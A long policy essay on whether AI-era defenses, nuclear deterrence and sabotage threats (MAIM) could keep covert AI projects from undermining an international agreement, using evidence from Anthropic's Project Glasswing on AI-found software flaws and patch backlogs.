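AI defenses are harder to assess than a submarine force. A government can count its submarines and send one to sea to learn whether anyone can follow it, and its rivals can watch the shipyards. But nobody can count the attacks that a country's AI defenses would stop, and defenders can't rehearse against a model they have never seen. If they publish details of their defenses to reassure themselves or a rival, they may show an attacker where to look.

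Lohn also examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis collected. Among the discouraging ones are that cyber conflict is hard to observe, that governments classify most of it, and that successful defense doesn't deter attackers. If the last is right, it undermines deterrence by denial. A failed nuclear first strike would probably end in the attacker's destruction, but a hacker who fails can try again.

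However, Bostrom quotes a former commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet who claimed that, for a period of the Cold War, the United States could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were, in port or at sea. If the commander was right, the two countries avoided nuclear war while the Soviet submarine force was much less secure than strategists generally believed. Deterrence can apparently work with a flawed safeguard, provided neither the people relying on it nor the people tempted to attack act on the flaw.

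The attacker also has doubts. Lohn also examines the proposition that cyber capabilities are short-lived and their effects hard to predict. A government can rehearse an attack on a copy of commercial software, but not on the mix of old and new equipment inside a foreign utility. Before trying to disarm a rival, it would have to trust hundreds of such attacks to work together.

That doubt may prevent an attack, but it won't necessarily persuade the defender to sign an agreement, because the defender can't see it. Defenses that a rival or an inspector can check would help more. Anyone who has a program and a proof that it contains no memory errors can run software to check the proof, and knowing the result doesn't help an attacker create an error. Inspectors could count air filters almost as easily as missiles. Showing that a utility's staff won't fall for a well-written phishing message would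 be much harder.

### Whether there is one balance to measure

People on both sides ask whether AI favors offense or defense, but some critics think the question is badly posed. The Course Correct rejects the idea of a single offense-defense balance. Two rival states might each attack the other, so there are at least two balances between them, and improving one may not make peace more likely.

In the blog's example, an imaginary Countryland must spend 3 on attack for every 1 that its neighbor Nationplace spends on defense. Nationplace, however, can attack for a sixth of what Countryland must spend to defend itself. The blog multiplies the two ratios:

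$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A product below 1 means the combined balance between the two countries favors attack. Attacking would be expensive for Countryland, at 3, but defending itself would cost even more, at 6. If Countryland fortified itself until Nationplace had to spend as much on attack as Countryland spent on defense, the product would rise to 3 and both countries would have reason to stay on the defensive.

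This favors building defenses until the blog adds a third country, Stateground, which has secret biological weapons but has never used them because the disease might spread back to its own people. Countryland's new walls would keep the disease in, so Stateground could now attack without that risk.

Something similar could happen with AI defenses. The reply to Bostrom assumed that governments would be afraid to release a germ that might infect their own populations. If one government had filtered the air in its buildings and its rival had not, the protected government would have less to fear and might be more tempted to attack. That is a reason to want rivals to build such defenses at the same pace. The Course Correct still supports some defensive technology, especially in biology, but doubts that it would do much to stop great powers from using these weapons against each other.

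Lohn is also wary of using a single measure for the balance between attack and defense. The balance could refer to the money each side spends, the damage an attack does, or how easily a weak state can threaten a strong one, and AI may affect these differently. He identifies 44 ways AI could change cyber conflict and concludes that some would help attackers and others defenders.

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technology, argued from history that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, using evidence such as the share of people who die in wars. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe welcomed the use of data and agreed that the question matters a great deal. But deaths in war are a poor measure, since politics and wealth affect them too. Some weapons have also greatly changed particular kinds of fighting. Cannons made castles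 obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire stopped infantry on the Western Front until tanks helped armies advance again.

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a huge shift toward offense to earlier predictions that falling oil production would destroy civilization. Oil did become expensive, but high prices led firms to find more and customers to use less. Similarly, potential victims spend more on protection when attacks get easier. The comparison works for threats that everyone can see, but not for a covert project. Water companies won't spend more on protection against a model they have never heard of, so they would begin to adjust only after the first attack.

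Published research may also make attackers look stronger than they are. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined 1,162 citations in 16 reviews of work on the security of AI systems and found 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15. Researchers often test attacks under favorable conditions, while reviewers hold defenses to a stricter standard. Some of the attackers' apparent advantage therefore comes from how people do the research, although a shortage of defense research would also leave real defenses weaker.

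### What each side needs to be true

The optimists need defenses to hold up in nearly every field where a successful attack could be decisive, because a severe enough failure in just one would prove the skeptics right.

| Question | Defenses could replace the submarines if | Defenses would trail if |
|---|---|---|
| Does a better model find different software flaws? | It mostly finds the same flaws sooner, and permitted models used at scale can catch up | It finds whole classes of flaw that permitted models can't see |
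| Can operators keep power and water running during an attack? | Crews restore service within hours or days | Failures spread, and last long enough to decide a war |
| Can societies contain a disease nobody has seen before? | Clean air, detection and rapid medicine work against unfamiliar germs | A designed germ spreads faster than all of them |
| Can rivals help each other build defenses? | They can share protection without sharing the means of attack | The same tools serve both purposes, or only one side gets protected |
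| How large a covert lead can a country tolerate? | Inspectors would notice a dangerous lead before the cheater could use it | A lead too small to notice is enough |
| Does nuclear retaliation still work? | A hidden model can't find submarines or cut their communications | It can, and defenses would have to carry the whole burden |

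## The view that nuclear retaliation and sabotage threats remain the safeguard

A third group of strategists doubts that an AI agreement needs new defenses to do what nuclear submarines did for arms control, because the submarines are still in service. If a government can devastate its rival even after the rival has used its best model against it, a secret AI project can't give the rival the advantage that would most tempt it to cheat. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make this case at length in their interview with 80,000 Hours.

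They think nuclear weapons limit what a richer or more advanced country can force on another. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times richer than North Korea, yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most. Winter-Levy expects nuclear weapons to limit an AI lead in the same way. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), agrees that even a country with a massive AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

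### What a better model would have to find

Navies find submarines mostly by listening for them, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater. The ocean distorts it, and commercial shipping adds more background noise every year. Winter-Levy imagines that AI could combine faint sonar traces with magnetic readings, since steel hulls disturb the local magnetic field, and with satellite radar images of the slight wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol continuously. But watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

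Many countermeasures don't require good AI. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, and Lalwani points out that they could cover roads with netting or build dummy trucks, while Winter-Levy adds that the real trucks could drive faster. This safeguard depends less on the covert lead than most software defenses do, because a country whose models were a year behind could still hang nets over its roads. AI might also help the side that is hiding. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes hypothetical underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine's behavior to draw hunters away.

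An attacker also can't rehearse a first strike. It would have to find and destroy every submarine, truck and silo at nearly the same moment, and it can't practice on the real ones without starting the war. Malicious code aimed at a nuclear command network would likewise have to be tested first on a model of that network, and the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an adviser claimed that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to risk the country on untried software.

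Even a highly effective first strike might not remove the threat of retaliation. 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) considers a case in which AI makes a first strike 95% effective. The remaining 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. If Russia had deployed 1,550 warheads, the old New START limit, about 78 would survive.

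Nuclear policy experts disagree about whether this settles the matter. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute over strikes that would destroy most of an arsenal. Most academics think destroying 90% of it is pointless because the other 10% would be devastating, while advocates of *damage limitation* see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. American policy has long followed the second view. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, found it fairly persuasive that a five-weapon attack differs greatly from a 300-weapon one. A hidden model that improved a first strike from 50% to 98% would therefore matter little to some leaders and a great deal to others, and inspectors can't know in advance which kind they are dealing with.

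### Missile defense and command networks

An attacker that failed to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons could try to shoot down the rest in flight, but this would be hard. Missiles between the United States and Russia or China travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive in less than 30 minutes. Each can release decoys that cost much less than the interceptors sent after them. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop a nuclear weapon carried by an underwater drone or smuggled into the country beforehand.

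He considers a cyberattack on command and communications the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, and the hardest to assess. Weaknesses almost certainly exist. The American network has more than 150 systems, and even an attack that only delayed orders might give the attacker time to hunt down trucks and submarines. But governments protect these networks better than almost any others, and an intruder who stays inside one long enough to be useful risks being discovered. The other side might then mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear war.

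Cutting a government off from its nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to fire back. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if the national command appeared to have been destroyed. A hidden AI model that broke every link between Moscow and its missiles might set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

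### If interceptors become cheap

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost has protected nuclear forces more than physics has. It uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralizing it. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country worried about its deterrent can add 100 missiles for $100 million, and its rival must spend $1 billion to stop them.

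Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this by the mid-2030s for a country with a large lead, because design, testing and paperwork account for much of the price of aerospace equipment. His example is a star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing and can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while the lagging country still paid $1 million for each missile, stopping those 100 extra missiles would cost $10 million. The leading country could then strike first, destroy most of the other side's weapons, and intercept the rest.

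The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale puts the accuracy of America's 44 interceptors at 55% each. Suppose 78 missiles with one warhead each survive a first strike, and the attacker wants a 99% chance of stopping them all. If every interceptor hits or misses independently, the attacker must fire enough of them at each missile to make it very unlikely that the missile gets through.

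| Price of an interceptor | Accuracy | Shots needed per missile | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 55% | 12 | $120 million |
| $100,000 | 55% | 12 | $1.2 million |
| $100,000 | 90% | 4 | $400,000 |

At today's accuracy, even the cheap interceptor leaves the retaliating side with a small advantage. That side loses its advantage if interceptors become both cheap and accurate, but would regain it by adding decoys that interceptors couldn't distinguish from warheads. Pimpale's conclusion could therefore be right, but a fall in price alone wouldn't be enough. A rich country might also decide to outspend its rival, whatever the cost ratio.

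Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival. By that estimate, a covert six-month lead gained by violating an AI agreement would be far too short. His plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites to look for submarines. A government might hide the model that designed this equipment, but it could hardly hide the launches, though Pimpale suggests it might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data center in space.

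Winter-Levy identifies a quicker and less visible danger. If a better model only helped analysts interpret satellite images and intercepted signals that a country already collects, nothing would change on the ground or in orbit, and rivals might not learn that their trucks had become easier to find. He thinks stability depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Better analysis could give a country such an advantage for a while, but interceptors probably couldn't.

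Secrecy would also limit what the leader could do with its advantage. As Pimpale acknowledges, a government can't threaten its rival with a disarming ability it keeps hidden, so it would have to fight a nuclear war and accept the chance that a few missiles would get through. If it revealed the ability, the rival might surrender without a war, but would more likely start working on countermeasures. Pimpale expects a leader with better AI to outpace those countermeasures.

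The lagging country could respond by building more missiles, raising its alert level or sabotaging the leader's AI. One objection to a treaty is that the leader would have no reason to give up an advantage that only it had. That objection has less force against an agreement signed before anyone has a large lead. Even before the interceptors exist, fear of such a lead might cause governments to allow less time for deciding whether to launch. Conversely, Horowitz (2026) tentatively finds that nuclear states seem less likely to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed when they are more confident in their ability to retaliate.

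### Threatening to sabotage the project itself

Other strategists don't want to wait to see whether missile submarines stay hidden. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think superintelligence could expose them, produce a working missile shield, or create weapons nobody has foreseen. Since no major power would accept that risk, they expect rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM.

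The sabotage would start quietly and become more violent if it failed. Spies would first learn what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often, which might look like ordinary training problems. Later steps include open cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, missile strikes on data centers, and finally attacks or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think large data centers are too exposed to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

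They want to preserve this weakness. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses so that neither side could escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar understandings against fortifying AI data centers. Mazarr advises hardening such facilities, and a country can't follow both pieces of advice for the same data center.

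MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe it as preemption, comparable to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur must know that the project exists, but because it acts before the dangerous model does, it doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike or proof of who launched one.

Jason Ross Arnold develops this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors and needed much less infrastructure. Senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come in spurts too quick for spies to follow, and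 work may be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying could also cause a crisis, because an agent sent to monitor a project can steal from it.

Because of these difficulties, a government might miss a dangerous project, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack it. Fear of the first mistake makes the second more likely. Nuclear tests were easier to detect. After the first Soviet bomb exploded in 1949, weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the air, though according to the Modern War Institute article, some senior American officials still refused to believe that a bomb had exploded. The article predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligent model.

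The objection is more serious for an AI agreement than for the open race that Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have in mind. In an open race, companies announce their models and build data centers that anyone can photograph. Once an agreement forbids such work, the only projects left are the ones someone is trying to hide, and threats of sabotage are least effective against those.

How likely discovery must be for the threat to deter cheating depends on what other penalties a cheating government would face. Suppose a hidden model would be worth 100 units to a government and cost 20 to build, and that rivals destroy the project whenever they discover it in time. The government gains 80 if it escapes notice and loses 20 if it doesn't, so cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is above 80%. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that loses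 its program to sabotage is hardly worse off than if it had stopped voluntarily. If rivals also imposed penalties worth 100, such as trade sanctions, cheating would lose on average whenever the chance of discovery was above 40%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to accept inspections, since a government that opens its data centers is less likely to see them attacked by mistake. They also think most forecasts leave months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would be enough time to act. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a policy, but it makes sabotage dependent on inspection, since inspectors would still have to find any covert project.

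It could still help them in another way. Disabling a data center might take only days, so a government that was ready to do it could act on a later warning than one that had to repair its own weak points. But the warning would have to come before the cheater finished training the model and copied it.

### Harm below the nuclear threshold

Even if the submarines stay hidden, they don't deter everything. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a monopoly on power, which would require overcoming nuclear deterrence, from what they call "subnuclear dominance". One weapon they say could confer such dominance is an AI-enabled cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure suddenly and comprehensively. A country attacked this way would still have all its warheads, but it would have to decide whether to use one in response.

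Winter-Levy doubts that such weapons would be enough to subdue a nuclear power, and calls the record of coercing nuclear states with sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks "extremely mixed". Hendrycks and Khoja add that nobody has taken down the American power grid, and that American generals have indicated a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Those warnings probably discourage an openly hostile attack on the whole grid. The threat of nuclear retaliation is much less believable after a three-day blackout in one region that a criminal gang or a faulty update might have caused.

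Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, finds the same weakness in threats of punishment when an attack is limited or deniable. Fearon also thinks the main danger lies outside war between great powers. He worries that advanced AI could help small groups and individuals make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and nuclear retaliation works poorly against people with no territory. A hostile government could exploit this by releasing a germ and making it look like the work of such a group.

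If nuclear forces still work, resilience only has to cover attacks that are too small to justify nuclear retaliation or too hard to trace, and protect the nuclear command networks themselves. Lalwani and Winter-Levy want governments to search those networks for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit.

Resilience might also force an attacker to act on a scale where the threat of retaliation is believable. If water companies can run their pumps by hand, a government that wants to cripple a country has to break into many more of them and stay there longer. Suppose each break-in has a 1% chance of leaving evidence that identifies the attacker, independently of the others. Ten break-ins would expose the attacker about 10% of the time, and 500 would do so more than 99% of the time. A single flaw in shared software could remove this advantage by letting the attacker into all 500 targets with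 one operation.

The same reasoning fails for a contagious disease, because an attacker has to release it only once. Nuclear-armed submarines offer little protection against a pathogen that nobody can trace, so a covert project's advantage in biology would depend almost entirely on how well societies can detect and contain an outbreak. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them would also have to rely on their defenses against every other kind of attack.

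## Software flaws: who gains from the best models

Software is the easiest field for testing whether defenses could make a hidden model harmless, because the industry keeps public records of the flaws it finds and repairs. It also had something close to an experiment in 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, gave a group of large firms a model much better at finding flaws than the models available to others. A researcher compared what firms with and without it did over the next six months.

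### From discovery to repair

Several people have to act before a software flaw stops being dangerous. Someone finds the flaw and reports it to the program's maintainers. The finder is often a security specialist at the firm that makes the program or an outside researcher hoping for a reward. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a correction, called a *patch*, and release it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the patch. Many maintainers of *open-source* software, which anyone can read and reuse, are unpaid volunteers.

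By convention, whoever finds a software flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers release one early, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most flaws that become public get an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, an international register.

The deployment lag is therefore a sum of delays:

$$D = D_{\text{find}} + D_{\text{confirm}} + D_{\text{patch}} + D_{\text{install}}$$

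Here $D_{\text{find}}$ is the time from when the defenders' best model could first find a flaw in a program to when somebody uses the model on that program. AI has shortened this delay the most. It also helps with the next two, since a model can often demonstrate that a flaw is real, and Anthropic attaches a draft patch to its reports when it has one, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Installation depends much less on AI, since somebody still has to test the new version, for example on a hospital's old equipment. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to be limited by how quickly flaws could be found, and is now limited by how quickly they can be checked, reported and patched.

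### A head start for some defenders

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Eleven other organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, got early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own programs and on open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organizations, and about 150 more in June. It barred companies under Chinese or Russian control, as it already did for its other models.

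The size of these defenders' lead matters for the comparison with a covert AI project. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks in a closed environment. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, one of the two strongest Chinese models, scored 21.4. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models did about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is close to the six-month covert lead in the water-pump example.

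In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called it untrue that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He offered no measurements, and the government tests suggest the model was ahead, although they mostly measure how well a model can use flaws rather than how many it finds.

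### What the firms with access did

Mosk collected all 176,384 CVE entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, along with 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database, and worked out whose products each flaw affected. He then compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before the launch and the six months after. Adding the few Russian firms that publish CVE entries made no difference.

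His method, *difference-in-differences*, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose firms with access go from 30 disclosed flaws a month to 72, while firms without it go from five to six. The first group's count has grown by a factor of 2.4 and the second's by 1.2, so the estimated effect of access is a factor of two. This estimate is correct only if both counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

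By this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month on a base of 29. Disclosures of flaws with above-average potential for damage rose by about 150%. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, rose about as much as the flaws that suit AI best, such as memory errors that make a program crash.

To check the result, Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect. The increase was still large when he left out any one firm. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules after April, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison.

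The choice of comparison group matters more. The increase is only about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms that weren't members at the launch. That comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so timing probably explains part of the gap between the two figures. But other non-Chinese firms were also disclosing more flaws, perhaps because they were using public AI models, so some of the larger increase might have happened with any modern tool, not just Mythos Preview.

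There is a similar puzzle about who found the extra flaws. Credited finds by the firms' own teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32, but this was only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders, who didn't have the model, roughly tripled, and most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Mosk doesn't establish what tools these newcomers used.

Established outside researchers seem to have shifted from Glasswing firms' code to other firms' code. Compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Mosk cautions that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the researchers did move, the program also gave some protection to firms that never had the model.

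### Whether attackers lost anything

More disclosures would do little for an AI agreement if attackers could still break in as easily as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change.

Suppose a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two of them. If a new model finds another 150 that no attacker knew about, the share they use falls from 2% to 0.8%, although they still use the same two. Mosk attributes the observed fall to this kind of dilution but calls it suggestive rather than established. Before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws each month within three months of publication. With numbers this small, he can rule out a doubling of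 attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

If defenders were finding flaws first, attackers should eventually run short of *zero-days*, flaws they exploit before anyone has published them. The Glasswing firms still had about four a month. Mosk points out that attackers had probably developed most of these before April, so a shortage would take longer to appear.

His data also cover only the attacks somebody noticed and reported. A government saving its best flaws for a war would add nothing to the count, so an unchanged number of known attacks is weak evidence about the attacker that matters for an AI agreement.

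### The repair queue

Mosk found that firms with access repaired flaws as quickly as before. He followed flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outside researchers' findings, had reported to software firms, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But he could observe only disclosed flaws, and firms usually disclose a flaw once they have a fix. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so many of the flaws they found may still be waiting for repair.

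The queue is easier to see in open-source software, because Anthropic has searched more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes the totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures for reports and patches to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
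|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws still without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, while the queue tripled. They patched about 100 flaws a month between the two dates. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the queue, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true pace is probably somewhat faster, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

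Checking possible flaws seems to cause longer delays than writing the patches. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says this human review limits its pace. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

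*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. It calculated that since early September Anthropic had added 11,813 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a small German website, points out that VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch. The ledger also leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products, so neither figure measures Glasswing as a whole. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

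VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as evidence that others had found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in its glossary as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings.

VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic now offers a scanner whose results maintainers check themselves, and that it has sent almost 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

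Attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws on the CVE list that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the findings matter little. But the number would also be low if defenders had found dangerous flaws before attackers did, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Repairs have gone much faster where the firm that searched the code also owned it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this was faster than the open-source work largely because the customers were repairing their own code. These figures come from the company that sells the models, but the explanation is plausible, since the customers didn't have to persuade outsiders to make the repairs.

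### Patches that nobody installs

Publishing a patch can increase the danger for people who haven't installed it, because it shows attackers where to look. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw increased by several orders of magnitude after it became public.

Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier, so why fixing them* summarizes an October 2026 report by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat that includes two estimates of how long repairs take. The security company Edgescan estimates that serious flaws in applications and the interfaces between them take an average of 54.81 days to fix, a figure for 2025 according to its *what the 2026 vulnerability statistics report tells us*. A separate study, which Kumari doesn't name, gives a half-life of 358 days for flaws in components that firms get from other suppliers.

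A half-life of 358 days means half of these flaws are still open after almost a year. If firms repair them at a steady rate, the share still open after $t$ days is $2^{-t/358}$, which is 84% after three months and 24% after two years. The figure probably understates how fast firms act in an emergency, because it presumably includes minor flaws they have decided to ignore.

Other measurements of repair time show conflicting trends. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that, in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, intruders got in through software flaws in 31% of cases and the median time to patch had risen from an earlier 32 days. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. These studies cover different customers and kinds of flaw, so firms that pay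 for security testing may be speeding up while others fall behind.

Attackers have been getting faster. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between the publication of a serious flaw and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws under attack fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. In a survey described in Security Today's *Unapplied Patches Drive Majority of Open Source Breaches* (2026), 61.4% of organizations that had an incident involving open-source software said a patch was already available at the time.

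Installing a patch can be expensive. IBM and Red Hat imagined a flaw in a component used by 285,000 business applications and estimated that fixing each one separately would take 5.7 million hours of engineering work and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application. Older programs often cost more to patch, because installing the latest version of a component may break something else.

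Red Hat's Lightwell program is an attempt to pay for this work centrally. Infosecurity Magazine reports that IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to it. When a customer reports a flaw in the version of a component it uses, Red Hat's engineers judge how serious the flaw is, adapt a fix to that version, agree on it with the open-source project, and send the customer a signed copy to install. Since June they have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java components.

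Lightwell should shorten the time needed to write and test patches, but customers still have to install them. Banks and card companies were among its first backers, and Red Hat limited the premium service to financial firms at first, with government, healthcare and telecommunications to follow. Its engineers also send their fixes back to the open-source projects, so a water company could benefit without being a customer if it runs a version the fix works on.

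Volunteer maintainers also need money. In a 2024 survey that Kumari cites, half of the open-source maintainers said they were unpaid or underpaid, and 60% had quit or considered quitting. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes the $35 million as credits, so it may help more with finding flaws than with paying maintainers.

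### If the hidden model were the better one

Glasswing gave defenders the better model and let them search first, but a covert AI project would give the cheater both advantages. Mosk himself expects that once attackers have comparable models, the two sides' relative abilities will decide the race.

The Chinese firms in his study were in roughly the position of defenders facing a hidden model, since they had AI tools but not the best ones. Their disclosures didn't rise the way the Glasswing firms' did, so they may have missed many flaws that a better model would have found. But the difference could also arise because most of them are much smaller than the Glasswing firms and Chinese rules restrict what they can share abroad. Nobody has published a search of their code with Mythos Preview, so we don't know how many such flaws remain.

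The flaws that two Anthropic models found in Firefox suggest how much a better model adds. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mythos Preview, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6, helped Mozilla find 271 in a later version. If a cheater had secretly had that two-month lead, it would have had many flaws to choose from in a program that its maintainers had just searched with good AI. However, Anthropic doesn't say how much computing each search used, and Opus 4.6 might have found many of the 271 if Mozilla had kept running it.

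Other evidence suggests that weaker tools find many of the same flaws. In an earlier post, VulnCheck noted that maintainers had apparently patched some flaws before Anthropic reported them. A team called AISLE had found and fixed one of these in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. The outsiders who tripled their reports to the Glasswing firms also did so without Mythos Preview. A more direct test would be to run an older model on a program until it stopped finding flaws, and then count the flaws a newer model still found. The result would help show whether defenders can make up for a covert lead by running permitted models at a larger scale.

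How much such a lead would add to the danger depends on repair times. The next table gives the exposure window, in months, until 90% of affected systems are safe. It assumes that repairs start when the defenders' model can first find the flaw, and that a constant share of the remaining systems is repaired each day. On that assumption, Edgescan's average repair time of 54.81 days corresponds to a half-life of 38 days.

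| Half-life of repairs | No covert lead | Six-month lead | 18-month lead |
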